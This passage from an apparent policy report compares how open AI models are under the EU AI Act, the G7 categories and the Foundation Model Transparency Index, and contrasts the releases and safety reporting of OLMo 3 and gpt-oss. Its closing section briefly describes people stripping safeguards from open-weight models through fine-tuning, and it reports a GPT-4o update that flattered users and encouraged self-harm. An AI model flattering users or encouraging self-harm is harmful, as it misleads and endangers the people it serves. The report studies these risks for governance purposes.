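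A safety rater could give a little credit for the policy itself and more for evidence of enforcement, such as how many reports Meta received and what it did about them. This would favor large companies, since a university laboratory is unlikely to have staff to pursue violators. It would also require disclosures that developers might refuse to make.

Muse Glimmer's license has no use policy, because Apache 2.0 permits use for any purpose. Meta says it instead evaluated the model against its own safety framework for open-weight releases. It also says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people can modify the weights and run them independently. Such measures initially affect every copy, including those used by people who never read the license, though people can train the safeguards away. A rubric criterion that rewarded only use restrictions would rate Llama 4 above Muse Glimmer,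 even if Meta had tested Muse Glimmer more thoroughly.

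## The EU exemption and the G7 categories: official definitions of open

The EU AI Act exempts the developers of some openly licensed models from part of their paperwork. Amanda Brock's warning about open-washing concerned this exemption, which gives companies a legal reason to care whether a model counts as open source. In 2026 the G7 adopted its own categories of openness, which divide models differently and have no legal effect.

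### What an open license excuses a developer from

The exemption covers general-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of task. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model may belong to this group if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. *Article 53*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, lists four main duties for developers of these models. The table adds a fifth, from Article 54.

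| Duty | Developer of a qualifying open-source model |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including how training and testing worked and the evaluation results, for regulators who ask | Exempt |
| Give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their products | Exempt |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based outside it | Exempt |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Must comply |
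| Publish a summary of the content used for training | Must comply |

To qualify for the EU exemption, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source license and publish its weights and information about its architecture and usage. The usage information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities, and limitations. The developer doesn't have to release training code or training data.

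The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, give two reasons for the exemption: openly licensed models help research and the European economy, and a developer who publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information is already very transparent. The second reason is only partly convincing, because weights and a description of the architecture don't show how the developer trained or tested the model, which the technical documentation has to cover. A developer can therefore qualify with a short account of what the model can and can't do, without keeping a record of how it determined this.

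The lawmakers recognized this problem for training data. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the data or about copyright compliance, so the duties covering those two areas still apply.

### Why the largest models lose the exemption

None of this relief applies to a model with systemic risk, meaning one capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models itself. Recital 104 states that transparency and an open license are not "a sufficient reason" to excuse the developer of such a model. The developer must notify the Commission and take on extra duties. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists these as testing the model for weaknesses and misuse,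 reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from cyberattacks.

Olmo 3 is probably below the threshold. The Commission lets developers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of processors, their running time in seconds, their peak speed and the average fraction of that speed they achieved. Ai2 used 1,024 processors for about 56 days. If each had a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total would be about 5 × 10²⁴ operations even at full speed, which is half the threshold.

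This method may underestimate the capability of distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) describes Meta's Muse Glimmer as a distilled version of Muse Spark. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model, though it does count the compute used to generate any synthetic data the developer keeps private. If a distilled model is more capable than others with the same compute total, the Commission would have to notice this and designate it.

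People who modify an open-weight model rarely take on a developer's duties. The Commission applies those duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough threshold is a modification that used more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's safeguards probably takes far less than that, so someone who did it might have no duties under these rules, even if the modified model was more dangerous than the original.

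### Which licenses and payments disqualify a model

The Commission explained how it interprets the exemption in July 2025, in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A license must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may require people to credit the developer or to share modified versions under the same terms. The European Commission (2025) gives four examples of terms that disqualify a license:

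- The license allows only research or other noncommercial use.
- It forbids people to distribute the model or its components.
- Companies above a certain number of users need an additional license.
- Certain uses require a separate commercial license.

The third is Meta's user threshold for Llama in all but name.

Payment can disqualify a model even if the license looks open. *Recital 103* excludes anything a developer provides for a price "or otherwise monetised", except in dealings between very small companies. The European Commission's examples include a model that is free for academics but not for businesses, one that people can get only by buying support, and one available only on the developer's own website, if the site charges for access or shows advertisements. Developers can still sell optional support or a premium version if the basic model remains free.

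Requiring personal data can also count as payment. The Commission makes an exception if the developer uses the data only for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. This exception is narrower than the one in Recital 103, which also accepts compatibility and interoperability as purposes. The rule could affect Apertus 1.5, whose download page records each person's agreement to a policy. The Commission allows reasonable security measures, such as verifying users, but Apertus's developers might have to show that they need the records for security.

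Meta's two Muse releases come out differently under these rules.

Muse Glimmer has an Apache 2.0 license, which grants all four rights and requires no payment. Glimmer should qualify for the exemption as long as Meta also publishes the information about architecture and use, and the model doesn't present systemic risk. Meta would still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The general description of the model's data that Meta gave at launch is unlikely to be detailed enough for the summary.

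Muse Spark Open should fail to qualify for the EU exemption because its license requires larger companies to sign a separate agreement before selling access, which matches the Commission's fourth example. If Meta charges for that agreement, the arrangement also counts as monetization. Without the exemption, Meta would have to provide the same documentation as for a closed model.

Llama 4 would fail too, but Meta might argue that the rules don't apply to it, because the model's license gives people in the EU no rights to it. The Commission accepts that argument only from developers who clearly exclude both use in the EU and use in products intended for the EU. Meta lets Europeans use products that other companies build on Llama 4, so its exclusion may be too narrow.

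### Restrictions that are meant to prevent harm

OSI rejects every restriction on use, but the Commission accepts some. It lets a license forbid uses that pose "a significant risk to public safety, security, or fundamental rights", if the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly single out certain people. BLOOM, which has a behavioral-use license, might therefore count as open source in the EU.

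That isn't certain. Elsewhere in the same guidelines, the Commission writes that the only restrictions a license should place on use are those on attribution and redistribution. Someone would also have to decide whether each of BLOOM's use restrictions is proportionate to a serious risk. A ban on helping to build weapons would easily pass that test, but a ban on embarrassing the developer would not.

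The Commission's approach has some appeal for a safety rater because it separates clauses that might prevent harm from clauses that protect a business. It also takes more judgment than OSI's rule, since two lawyers could disagree about which clauses in the same license are proportionate.

### The training summary and data information

The Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content, written to a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The summary is partly meant to let copyright holders find out whether a developer may have used their work. The "data information" required by OSI's definition is meant for people who want to rebuild the model.

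A summary could meet a newspaper publisher's main need by showing whether the developer collected articles from its website. It could still be of little use to an engineer, who also needs to know how the developer filtered, labeled and mixed those articles, and where to get the rest of the data. A developer could therefore meet its EU duties for a model that fails OSI's definition, even if the model has an Apache license. However, OSI requires data information only from developers who want to call a model open source, while the Act also requires a summary from developers of closed models.

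Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission won't require them to retrain those models and accepts that some records no longer exist, but they must disclose and justify the gaps.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order developers to withdraw them, and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

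The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates them to August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24. Some were about safety and security. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed training summary or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. By October the Commission was reviewing the replies, some of them from Chinese companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the first real test of the rules to incidents at AI laboratories.

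No published account of these cases describes a dispute over whether a model was open source. There could still have been one, since the Commission hasn't named the companies it wrote to. An open license would not have excused the 30 companies anyway, because open-source developers must also provide a training summary.

### The four G7 categories

The G7 digital and technology ministers (2026) approved their *Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language* in Paris on May 29, 2026. The document is nonbinding, but the ministers hope that governments, companies and researchers will use its terms.

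| Category | License | What the developer must release, free of charge |
|---|---|---|
| Weights Available AI | Restricts use, for example by business, region or purpose | Weights and the code needed to run them |
| Open Weights AI | Open | The same |
| Open Source AI | Open | The same, plus training code and training data, with data information in place of any data that the developer cannot share |
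| Open Source AI with Open Data | Open | All of the above, with the full training data and no exceptions |

A developer can move a model from the first category to the second just by changing the license. Meta could do this for Muse Spark Open without publishing any new files. Reaching the third is much harder, because the developer has to publish the data-processing and training code and then deal with the data itself. Reaching the fourth may be legally impossible for some models.

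According to the Open Source Initiative (2026), its staff spent three months helping to draft the document. The document is stricter than OSI's own definition in one respect, because it lets a developer withhold data only if sharing it is "legally or technically impossible". OSI's wording left unclear how to classify a model whose developer could legally share the dataset but prefers not to. Under the G7's categories, that model is only Open Weights AI. The ministers don't explain what makes sharing technically impossible, and a company with an enormous dataset might try to use that exception.

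The G7 ministers write that openness "exists on a spectrum", but their categories apply pass-or-fail requirements in order, starting with the license. Although BLOOM has published code and well-documented data, its license puts it in the lowest category with Llama 4. The European index instead adds up scores across criteria, and it ranks BLOOMZ far above Llama 4.

The document mentions open-washing once, without defining it, as something that clearer language would help to avoid. It does offer a practical remedy, which is that anyone who calls an AI model open should at least state which components are available and whether restrictions apply. For BLOOM, such a statement would be more informative than the category. The advice is voluntary, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

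The categories are not based on safety. The ministers acknowledge concerns about dual use and security vulnerabilities, and call for more work on the risks, such as malicious use, of AI "that is not fully open". Excluding fully open models is odd, since a criminal can misuse their weights just as easily.

### RedMonk's count of models

Few well-known models reach the upper two categories. Soon after the ministers published the categories, Stephen O'Grady of RedMonk, an analyst firm that studies software developers, applied them to 68 models in *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*. He counts 28 as closed, 20 as Weights Available AI, 20 as Open Weights AI, and none as Open Source AI, with or without open data.

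O'Grady calls the sample "large" and "representative", but it is doubtful that it is representative. It came from RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026), a comparison of benchmark scores from May 15, to which he had added a few models. There he says he chose benchmarks with a reasonable history and scores for many models, but he doesn't say how he chose the models. He also left out Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia, whose data, code and weights are public, because they weren't "particularly competitive" with the others.

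The count of zero in the upper categories therefore depends on which models were selected. It is decent evidence that leading companies don't publish their training data and code, but not that nobody does. Some developers come close, and O'Grady notes that DeepSeek released code for reinforcement learning but not for the whole training process.

He concludes that the G7 has made the definition of open source AI irrelevant, at least until open source models become more competitive, and that "open weights" will become the usual term. He is probably right about companies choosing a chatbot, but researchers who need to search the training data have good reason to care about the upper categories, even if the models in them score lower on benchmarks.

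The survey also shows that the vocabulary isn't settled. On May 15, O'Grady used "open weight" for models with restrictive licenses, such as Llama, and "fully open" for models with an OSI-approved license, regardless of what their developers withheld. The G7 calls the first group "Weights Available" and the second "Open Weights." A reader comparing the two articles could easily put Llama in the wrong group.

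By September, RedMonk was tracking 96 models and counted 51 percent as open in some fashion, compared with 59 percent in the earlier sample. Developers may be releasing weights less often, or RedMonk may have added more closed models. Models in the same family can fall into different categories. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8 under Apache 2.0 but put a restrictive license on the 2.4-trillion-parameter version.

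### Whether legal relief rewards open-washing

The EU and the G7 can give the same release quite different treatment. The table assumes that none of these models has systemic risk.

| Release | G7 category | EU exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | One of the upper two, depending on the data's license | Should qualify |
| Muse Glimmer | Open Weights AI | Should qualify |
| BLOOM | Weights Available AI | Might qualify, if its restrictions are proportionate |
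| Muse Spark Open | Weights Available AI | Should fail |
| Llama 4 | Weights Available AI | Should fail |

Calling a model open source does not by itself qualify a company for the exemption, though critics such as Liesenfeld and Dingemanse worry that companies will use the label to avoid scrutiny. The exemption depends on the license, and the Commission has specifically ruled out user thresholds and separate commercial licenses. A company with a license like Llama's must still provide the documentation, even if it calls its model open source.

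That reply works well against false claims about licenses if somebody checks. Regulators see the technical documentation only if they ask for it, so a developer who wrongly assumed it was exempt might go unnoticed for years. The Commission can also revise its guidelines, and the EU's Court of Justice may interpret the Act differently. Still, the risk of a fine probably outweighs the cost of writing the documents, especially for a large company.

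The reply doesn't work against the other kind of open-washing, in which the license is open but most of the components are missing. Muse Glimmer and Olmo 3 get the same exemption, although Ai2 published Olmo 3's data and training code and Meta did not publish Muse Glimmer's. Meta has no legal incentive to publish more, and it can point to EU law if anyone objects to the term "open source". The Act could reduce this problem by requiring evaluation results from all developers, or by limiting the exemption to releases that include training code. Either change would also burden small developers, who benefit most from the exemption. A university group may have nobody to write regulatory documents, while a large company needs staff for this anyway because of its other models.

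The G7 avoids the problem by attaching no benefit to its categories. A company that claims a higher category than it should may improve its reputation, or damage it if caught, but nothing else is at stake. If governments later use the categories for grants or public purchasing, companies will have the same reason to overstate their openness, and somebody will need to check their claims.

A transparency rater should be careful about giving credit for compliance with the EU AI Act. Developers of closed models comply by writing technical documentation that the public may never see, and those whose models are exempt don't have to write any. A rater who wants to know how Meta tested Muse Glimmer has to look for the actual test results, because the Act may not require Meta to keep them.

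## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: does openness bring disclosure?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they tell the public about their AI. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks, roughly what the EU AI Act calls a general-purpose model. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the index, and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes it. The index covers both open-weight and closed developers, so it can help show whether companies that publish their weights also disclose more about the rest of their work.

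### One hundred yes-or-no indicators

The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point with no partial credit. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, divide them into three domains:

- Upstream (34 indicators): the data, labor, computing power, code and money that went into the model.
- Model (30 indicators): its design, abilities, risks, safeguards and release.
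- Downstream (36 indicators): who uses it and for what, and how the company sets and enforces rules for its use.

The criteria are fairly exact. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* lists them next to the evidence for each score. To earn the point for data size, a developer must give the amount of each type of data to one significant figure, such as 4 trillion tokens of text. The hardware point requires both the type and the number of processors. For Llama 4, Meta disclosed the type and the total processing time, 7.38 million hours, but not the number of processors. Another indicator, "data replicability", uses OSI's requirement that developers list their public and purchasable data. Only IBM earned that point in 2025.

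The index awards points for disclosure, so a company that publishes alarming results from a risk test earns the same point as one that publishes reassuring results. The total therefore can't be used as a safety score.

For the 2025 edition, the index team contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports on six others from public documents, with an AI agent helping to search. The remaining ten declined or didn't answer. Two team members scored each indicator separately, agreed 89 percent of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had a week to respond to its scores. Their corrections and new disclosures raised scores by 9.7 points on average, and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs gained 19.

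This method rewards companies for taking part. The seven that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Some information, such as a chart of which teams built the model, is unlikely to be public until a company writes it down for the index. The six may also be more secretive in general, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the method.

### The December 2025 scores

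The table combines the scores with the list of rated models in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

| Company and rated model | Weights | Author of the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 95 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Closed | Index team | 46 |
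| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Closed | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Index team | 32 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Open | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Open | Index team | 26 |
| Mistral, Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | Index team | 18 |
| Midjourney, Midjourney V7 | Closed | Index team | 14 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Closed | Index team | 14 |

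The mean score is 40.69, which the paper's abstract gives as 40 and the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), rounds to 41. The paper also gives two different scores each for Anthropic (43 and 46) and Meta (28 and 31). The higher scores are probably correct, since they produce the published mean.

On average, the five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones in all three domains, by the most in the upstream domain. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which Wan and colleagues describe as arguably the most prominent open-weight developers of 2025, all finished in the bottom half.

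Stanford HAI also separates openness from transparency, and counts a model as open if the public can get its weights. It warns against assuming that a company that releases weights will also disclose its computing power, risk assessments or the effects of its products. A company can also score well on transparency without releasing its model's weights, as Writer, which sells AI to businesses, did when it came second in the index.

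### How much of the lead comes from IBM

The five open-weight developers in the table score 50 on average and the eight closed developers score 34.9, but most of that lead comes from one company.

| Comparison | Open-weight | Closed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 13 companies | 50.0 | 34.9 | +15.1 |
| Mean without IBM | 38.8 | 34.9 | +3.9 |
| Mean without IBM and Writer, the top company in each group | 38.8 | 29.6 | +9.2 |
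| Median of all 13 companies | 32 | 37 | −5 |

Leaving out only IBM is somewhat unfair to the open-weight group, because the closed group keeps its top scorer, Writer. Leaving out both restores the open-weight group's lead, at 9 points. But the closed developers are ahead by the median, which a single very high score can't pull upward. Because the leading group depends on which average is used, the result is weak evidence of a general tendency.

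Chance could also produce a lead this large. Of the 1,287 ways to assign the "open" label to five of these 13 companies, about 15 percent give the open group an average of 50 or more.

Alibaba's score of 26 shows that a company can publish its weights and disclose little else. But data from five companies can't establish that publishing weights makes a company disclose more, or how large the difference typically is among the hundreds of developers outside the index.

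The type of customer might explain the scores equally well. IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon sell mainly to other businesses, and they average 68. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the risk when they build a model into a product. Among the nine companies with consumer or mixed businesses, the open-weight developers average 29.7 and the closed ones 28, so publishing weights seems to make little difference there.

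Some evidence favors the open-weight developers. Among the six companies whose reports the index team compiled, the two with open weights average 29 and the four closed ones average 23. None of these six had the advantage of writing its own report, but this comparison rests on even fewer companies.

The index also covers only companies, because universities and nonprofits work differently. This leaves out the developers who release the most, such as Ai2, which makes the Olmo models. The index's findings about "open" developers therefore apply only to companies that publish weights, most of which do not release their training data or code. IBM was the only one to release code that lets others train and run its model.

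### Points that come with the weights

Some indicators favor open-weight developers because of what they measure. One is whether the company has released the weights. Another is whether it discloses the model's basic properties, such as its size and the types of input it accepts, and a third is whether it describes the architecture in detail. Anyone who downloads a model can work out much of this from the files, so the company has little reason to keep it secret.

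All five open-weight developers earned all three of these points. The eight closed developers earned one in total, which went to Writer for basic properties. Removing these three indicators reduces the open-weight lead from 15.1 points to about 12.3, so they explain only a small part of the overall difference. Without IBM, however, the lead is 3.9 points, and removing the indicators reduces it to 1.

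An indicator on intermediate tokens, the text that a reasoning model produces before its answer, may also favor open-weight developers, because people who run the model themselves can see all of that text. A company that hosts a model can hide the text, but can also earn the point by showing it to users.

A fair argument for keeping the three indicators in a transparency index is that published weights let outsiders check a company's description of its architecture, which they couldn't do with a closed model. But a rater who also gives credit for openness elsewhere would count the same release twice.

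Releasing weights reveals much less about subjects that matter to a safety rater. Alibaba earned none of the five points on risks, and DeepSeek and Meta earned one each, while Anthropic and OpenAI earned three each. Alibaba and Meta earned no points on the safeguards added in training, while Anthropic and OpenAI each earned four out of five. Outsiders can run their own tests on downloaded weights, but the weights don't show which tests the company ran before release or what it decided not to address.

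Publishing weights also reveals little about training data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed the size of their datasets but no other property, such as the mix of languages. AI21 Labs didn't even disclose the size.

### Points that a downloadable model makes harder to earn

*How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert et al., 2023), published soon after the index's first edition, makes the opposite objection, that the index penalizes open releases. The paper's main example is BLOOMZ. It counts more than ten indicators that make no sense for a research model with a permissive license, such as the number of people the model affected and the share of its applications in each market sector. The developers of BLOOMZ had no way to know these figures, and secretly monitoring downloads would have betrayed their users.

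BLOOMZ also lost points for not disclosing its permitted uses, although its RAIL license covers them. Lambert and his coauthors corrected these and other mistakes and put its score at 87. All four had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had, so an independent scorer might score it lower. More fundamentally, they object that the index treats a model as a hosted service with terms, accounts and customer support, and so measures how well a company documents a product.

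The 2025 edition addresses some of these problems. It leaves out nonprofits, so no developer loses points for failing to report on customers it doesn't have, but this also removes the developers that might have scored best on data and code. Wan and colleagues replaced the indicators on justifying and appealing enforcement decisions. Several of the new usage indicators apply only to channels for which the developer has data. A company can also earn some points by disclosing that it lacks a piece of information and naming whoever holds it. This helps a company that trained its model on a rented cloud, but a developer that posts its model for anyone to download can't name everyone who has downloaded it.

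The objection is weaker for the remaining companies. Alibaba and DeepSeek offer both a mobile app and an API, and Meta has an app, so they could report how people use those services without tracking downloads. None of the three earned any of the five points on usage data, while IBM earned four.

The effect on the comparison is small, because open-weight developers averaged 1 of those five points and closed developers about 1.4. If we exclude IBM, the usage indicators and the three indicators that come with the weights, open-weight developers lead by about 2 points. Neither objection changes the overall result much, partly because each concerns only a few of the 100 indicators.

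Lambert and his coauthors have a better case when they call the index a "pay-to-win game" in which companies gain points by hiring people to write documents. Engaging with the index clearly helps, since companies that wrote their own reports scored higher. Wan and colleagues also note that nearly all of IBM's answers follow the format of the examples they supplied. But IBM also released code and gave outside parties access to its training data.

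The index's scores don't always show whether outsiders can check a statement. IBM put the cost of its model at $10 million and Writer put its own at $7 million to $8 million. Both earned the point, although outsiders can't easily confirm either figure. A rater who reuses the scores could mark which disclosures outsiders have verified. Doing this for all 100 indicators would take a lot of work, so it might make sense to start with those on risk.

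### Rating Mistral by one model

The index scores each company on a single flagship model, which can misrepresent companies that publish the weights of some models but not others. Mistral is known for its open-weight models, but the index rated it on Mistral Medium 3, which it released in May 2025 without publishing the weights, according to Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3*. Willison (2025) noted that customers could still run the model on their own machines if they had at least four of the specialized processors it needs. Since the public couldn't download it, Wan and colleagues classed its release as "API" and put Mistral in the closed group.

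If Mistral, with its 18 points, were counted as an open-weight company, the open-weight average would fall to 44.7 and the closed average would rise to 37.3. This would cut the open-weight lead to 7.4 points, about half the original. If IBM were also excluded, the closed developers would lead by 2.7 points, so which group leads without IBM depends on how Mistral is classified.

Rating Mistral on an open-weight model would also change its score, but probably not by much. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announced Mistral Large 3, its most capable model at the time, a week before the index came out, too late for an edition that rated flagship models as of May. The model would have earned the point for open weights and probably the two points for basic properties and architecture. Mistral's disclosure about its processors might have earned another, bringing its total score to about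 22.

Mistral would have scored no points for training data. On a help page quoted by Stanford CRFM, the company says, "We do not communicate on our training datasets." This policy covers both its open and closed models.

Mistral scored 55 in the 2024 edition, when its report covered the open-weight Mistral 7B. The 37-point drop in 2025 might be partly due to the change of model. Mistral also wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs went the other way, from the closed Jurassic-2 to the open-weight Jamba, and its score fell by less than 10 points. These two cases provide no evidence that publishing weights raises a score by itself, but the indicators changed too much between editions to rule it out.

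Google and OpenAI have the same problem as Mistral. The index rated them on Gemini 2.5 and o3, not on their open-weight Gemma and gpt-oss models. Meta has since become harder to classify, because it has released some Muse models but not Muse Wonder. A new edition could class Meta as open or closed depending on which model counts as the flagship.

A rater could avoid this by scoring each model separately and reporting company policies, such as whistleblower protection, only once. That would take much more work, and a company with many small models could hide a poor score among better ones. An easier solution is to print the model's name beside the company's whenever the score appears.

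### The earlier editions and the missing 2026 one

The first edition of the index, published in October 2023, scored ten companies using only public information. The average score was 37, and Meta had the highest with 54. Of the four companies well above the average, Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI had open-weight flagship models, and OpenAI did not.

For the May 2024 edition, the team asked companies to write reports instead, and 14 did. The average score rose to 58 and the top score to 85. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) attributes much of the increase to new disclosures, which averaged 16.6 indicators per company. Open-weight developers again scored higher overall, but their lead was smaller than in 2023. The new method probably helped closed developers catch up, since they could now disclose information that open-weight developers had already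 published.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest score | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Index team |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies, and the index team for six |

The fall from 58 to 41 is not a direct measure of declining transparency, because the indicators, the companies and the method of collecting information all changed. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators. In the 2025 edition, only 9 of the indicators are unchanged, 55 are new, and the rest are revised versions of old ones. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had said that the indicators would change as the technology did. Many became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for describing a few of its model's abilities in broad terms, but now it must list the ones it specifically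 trained for.

Individual disclosures are better evidence of decline because they don't depend on how the index scored them. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 and then stopped. Meta described the behaviors it restricted in Llama 2 but published nothing similar for Llama 4.

The 2025 edition appears to be the latest. The project's page listed no successor in July 2026, and there has been no sign of one since. The paper Wan and colleagues published in a journal in 2026 covers the December 2025 results rather than a new edition.

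A new edition could show whether the EU AI Act has changed what companies publish about their data. Wan and colleagues based some of their data indicators on the categories in the EU's template for training summaries, and they expect scores to rise because of the legal requirement. Both open-weight and closed developers must publish a summary, so the rule may well narrow the difference between them.

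## OLMo and gpt-oss: should releasing more raise or lower a safety score?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index doesn't compare Ai2's Olmo models with OpenAI's gpt-oss, because it leaves out nonprofits such as Ai2 and rated OpenAI on a closed model. Both developers published weights under the Apache 2.0 license. Ai2 also published its training data, code and checkpoints. OpenAI kept those private, but it tested what could happen if someone retrained gpt-oss to cause harm and published a paper about the tests.

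### What each developer released

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) notes that the company had long opposed open-sourcing its leading models.

Ai2 released Olmo 3 that November and updated it to Olmo 3.1 in December. InfoQ (2025) reports that the datasets and other training material also have permissive licenses. Ai2 added Olmicro, the suite of five small models, in November 2026. Olmo 3 is the better match for gpt-oss because it includes models already trained as assistants, while the Olmicro models are base models meant for research.

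| Component | Olmo 3 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Published | Published |
| Training data | Published (Dolma 3 for pretraining, Dolci for fine-tuning) | Withheld |
| Training code | Published | Withheld |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Published | Withheld |
| Documentation | Technical report and training logs | Model card and a paper on tampering tests |

Ai2 also published OLMES, a set of tools for repeating its evaluations, according to The Decoder.

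The best comparison of safety reporting covers gpt-oss but not Olmo 3. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the documentation for the most popular open-weight model of 2025 from each of the ten organizations with the most downloads, looking for five safeguards that still matter once people can download a model.

| Safeguard | In the gpt-oss documentation | Developers who reported it |
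|---|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | One paragraph | 6 of 10 |
| Training that makes safeguards harder to remove | No mention | 0 of 10 |
| Testing a deliberately tampered version | A separate paper | 1 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | No mention | 0 of 10 |
| Methods for tracing copies and modified versions | No mention | 0 of 10 |

OpenAI was the only developer to report tampering tests, in which a developer fine-tunes its own model to be harmful and measures how dangerous it becomes. Casper and colleagues warn against treating their survey as a scorecard. It records only what developers reported, so it doesn't show whether a method worked, and a developer may have used a safeguard without mentioning it.

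Olmo 3 came out after the survey's October 2025 cutoff. Casper and colleagues say they know of no other frontier open-weight model with published tampering tests, but they may not have been thinking of a research model with 32 billion weights. Ai2's benchmark suite for base models, introduced with Olmo 3, covers multiple-choice questions, reading, mathematics and coding. Base models haven't yet learned to refuse requests, so those scores don't show how safe the finished assistants are.

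### Whether the rankings reverse

Olmo 3 ranks well above gpt-oss on openness. In August 2026, it was fourth of 123 entries in the European Open Source AI Index, and gpt-oss was 61st. Under the Model Openness Framework, Olmo 3 should reach Class I, while gpt-oss could reach Class III at best because OpenAI withheld the training code.

A safety rubric that gave a lot of weight to tests before release could well rank gpt-oss above OLMo, because OpenAI reported testing what fine-tuning could do to gpt-oss. An indicator on protecting safeguards from fine-tuning might not separate the two models, because OpenAI reported no training designed to resist fine-tuning.

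The evidence therefore supports reversing the ranking on one important indicator, but not on safety as a whole. A rubric based on whether outsiders can investigate the causes of a model's behavior would put Olmo 3 first again. A rubric based on how much harm each model could do might also favor Olmo 3 if gpt-oss-120b is more capable, as its size suggests. That result would reflect the models' capabilities more than how carefully either developer worked.

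### What each component gives an auditor and a misuser

| Component | What an auditor gains | What a misuser gains | Whether the developer can undo the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A way to study the model's internals and test tampered versions | A working model with no monitoring or account bans | No, but it can slow the spread |
| Training code | The exact method, including how the developer taught refusals | Little, unless they have the computers to train a large model | No, but the code becomes outdated |
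| Training data | The source of a behavior, and anything a filter missed | Usually little, but more if the data includes hazardous text | No, since deleting one copy leaves the others |
| Checkpoints | The point at which an ability or fault appeared | A version from before the safety training | No |
| Evaluation code | A check on the developer's results | A way to measure whether a modification worked | No, but the developer can write new tests |
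| Documentation | An account of what the developer tested and found | Hints about known weaknesses | Partly, because readers can switch to a corrected version |

A model's weights matter most to both auditors and misusers. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, names full-access audits as one of the two most important ways to manage the risk of open-weight models. An auditor who can only send questions to a model can't find out what it would do after someone retrained it. A misuser needs the weights to do that retraining. The institute writes that people can undo current safety fine-tuning in minutes with dozens of training examples.

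According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened safeguards through ordinary fine-tuning, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change.

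A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to replace a faulty version for every user. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If someone found a serious fault, OpenAI could stop offering the file and publish a better model, but existing copies would still work.

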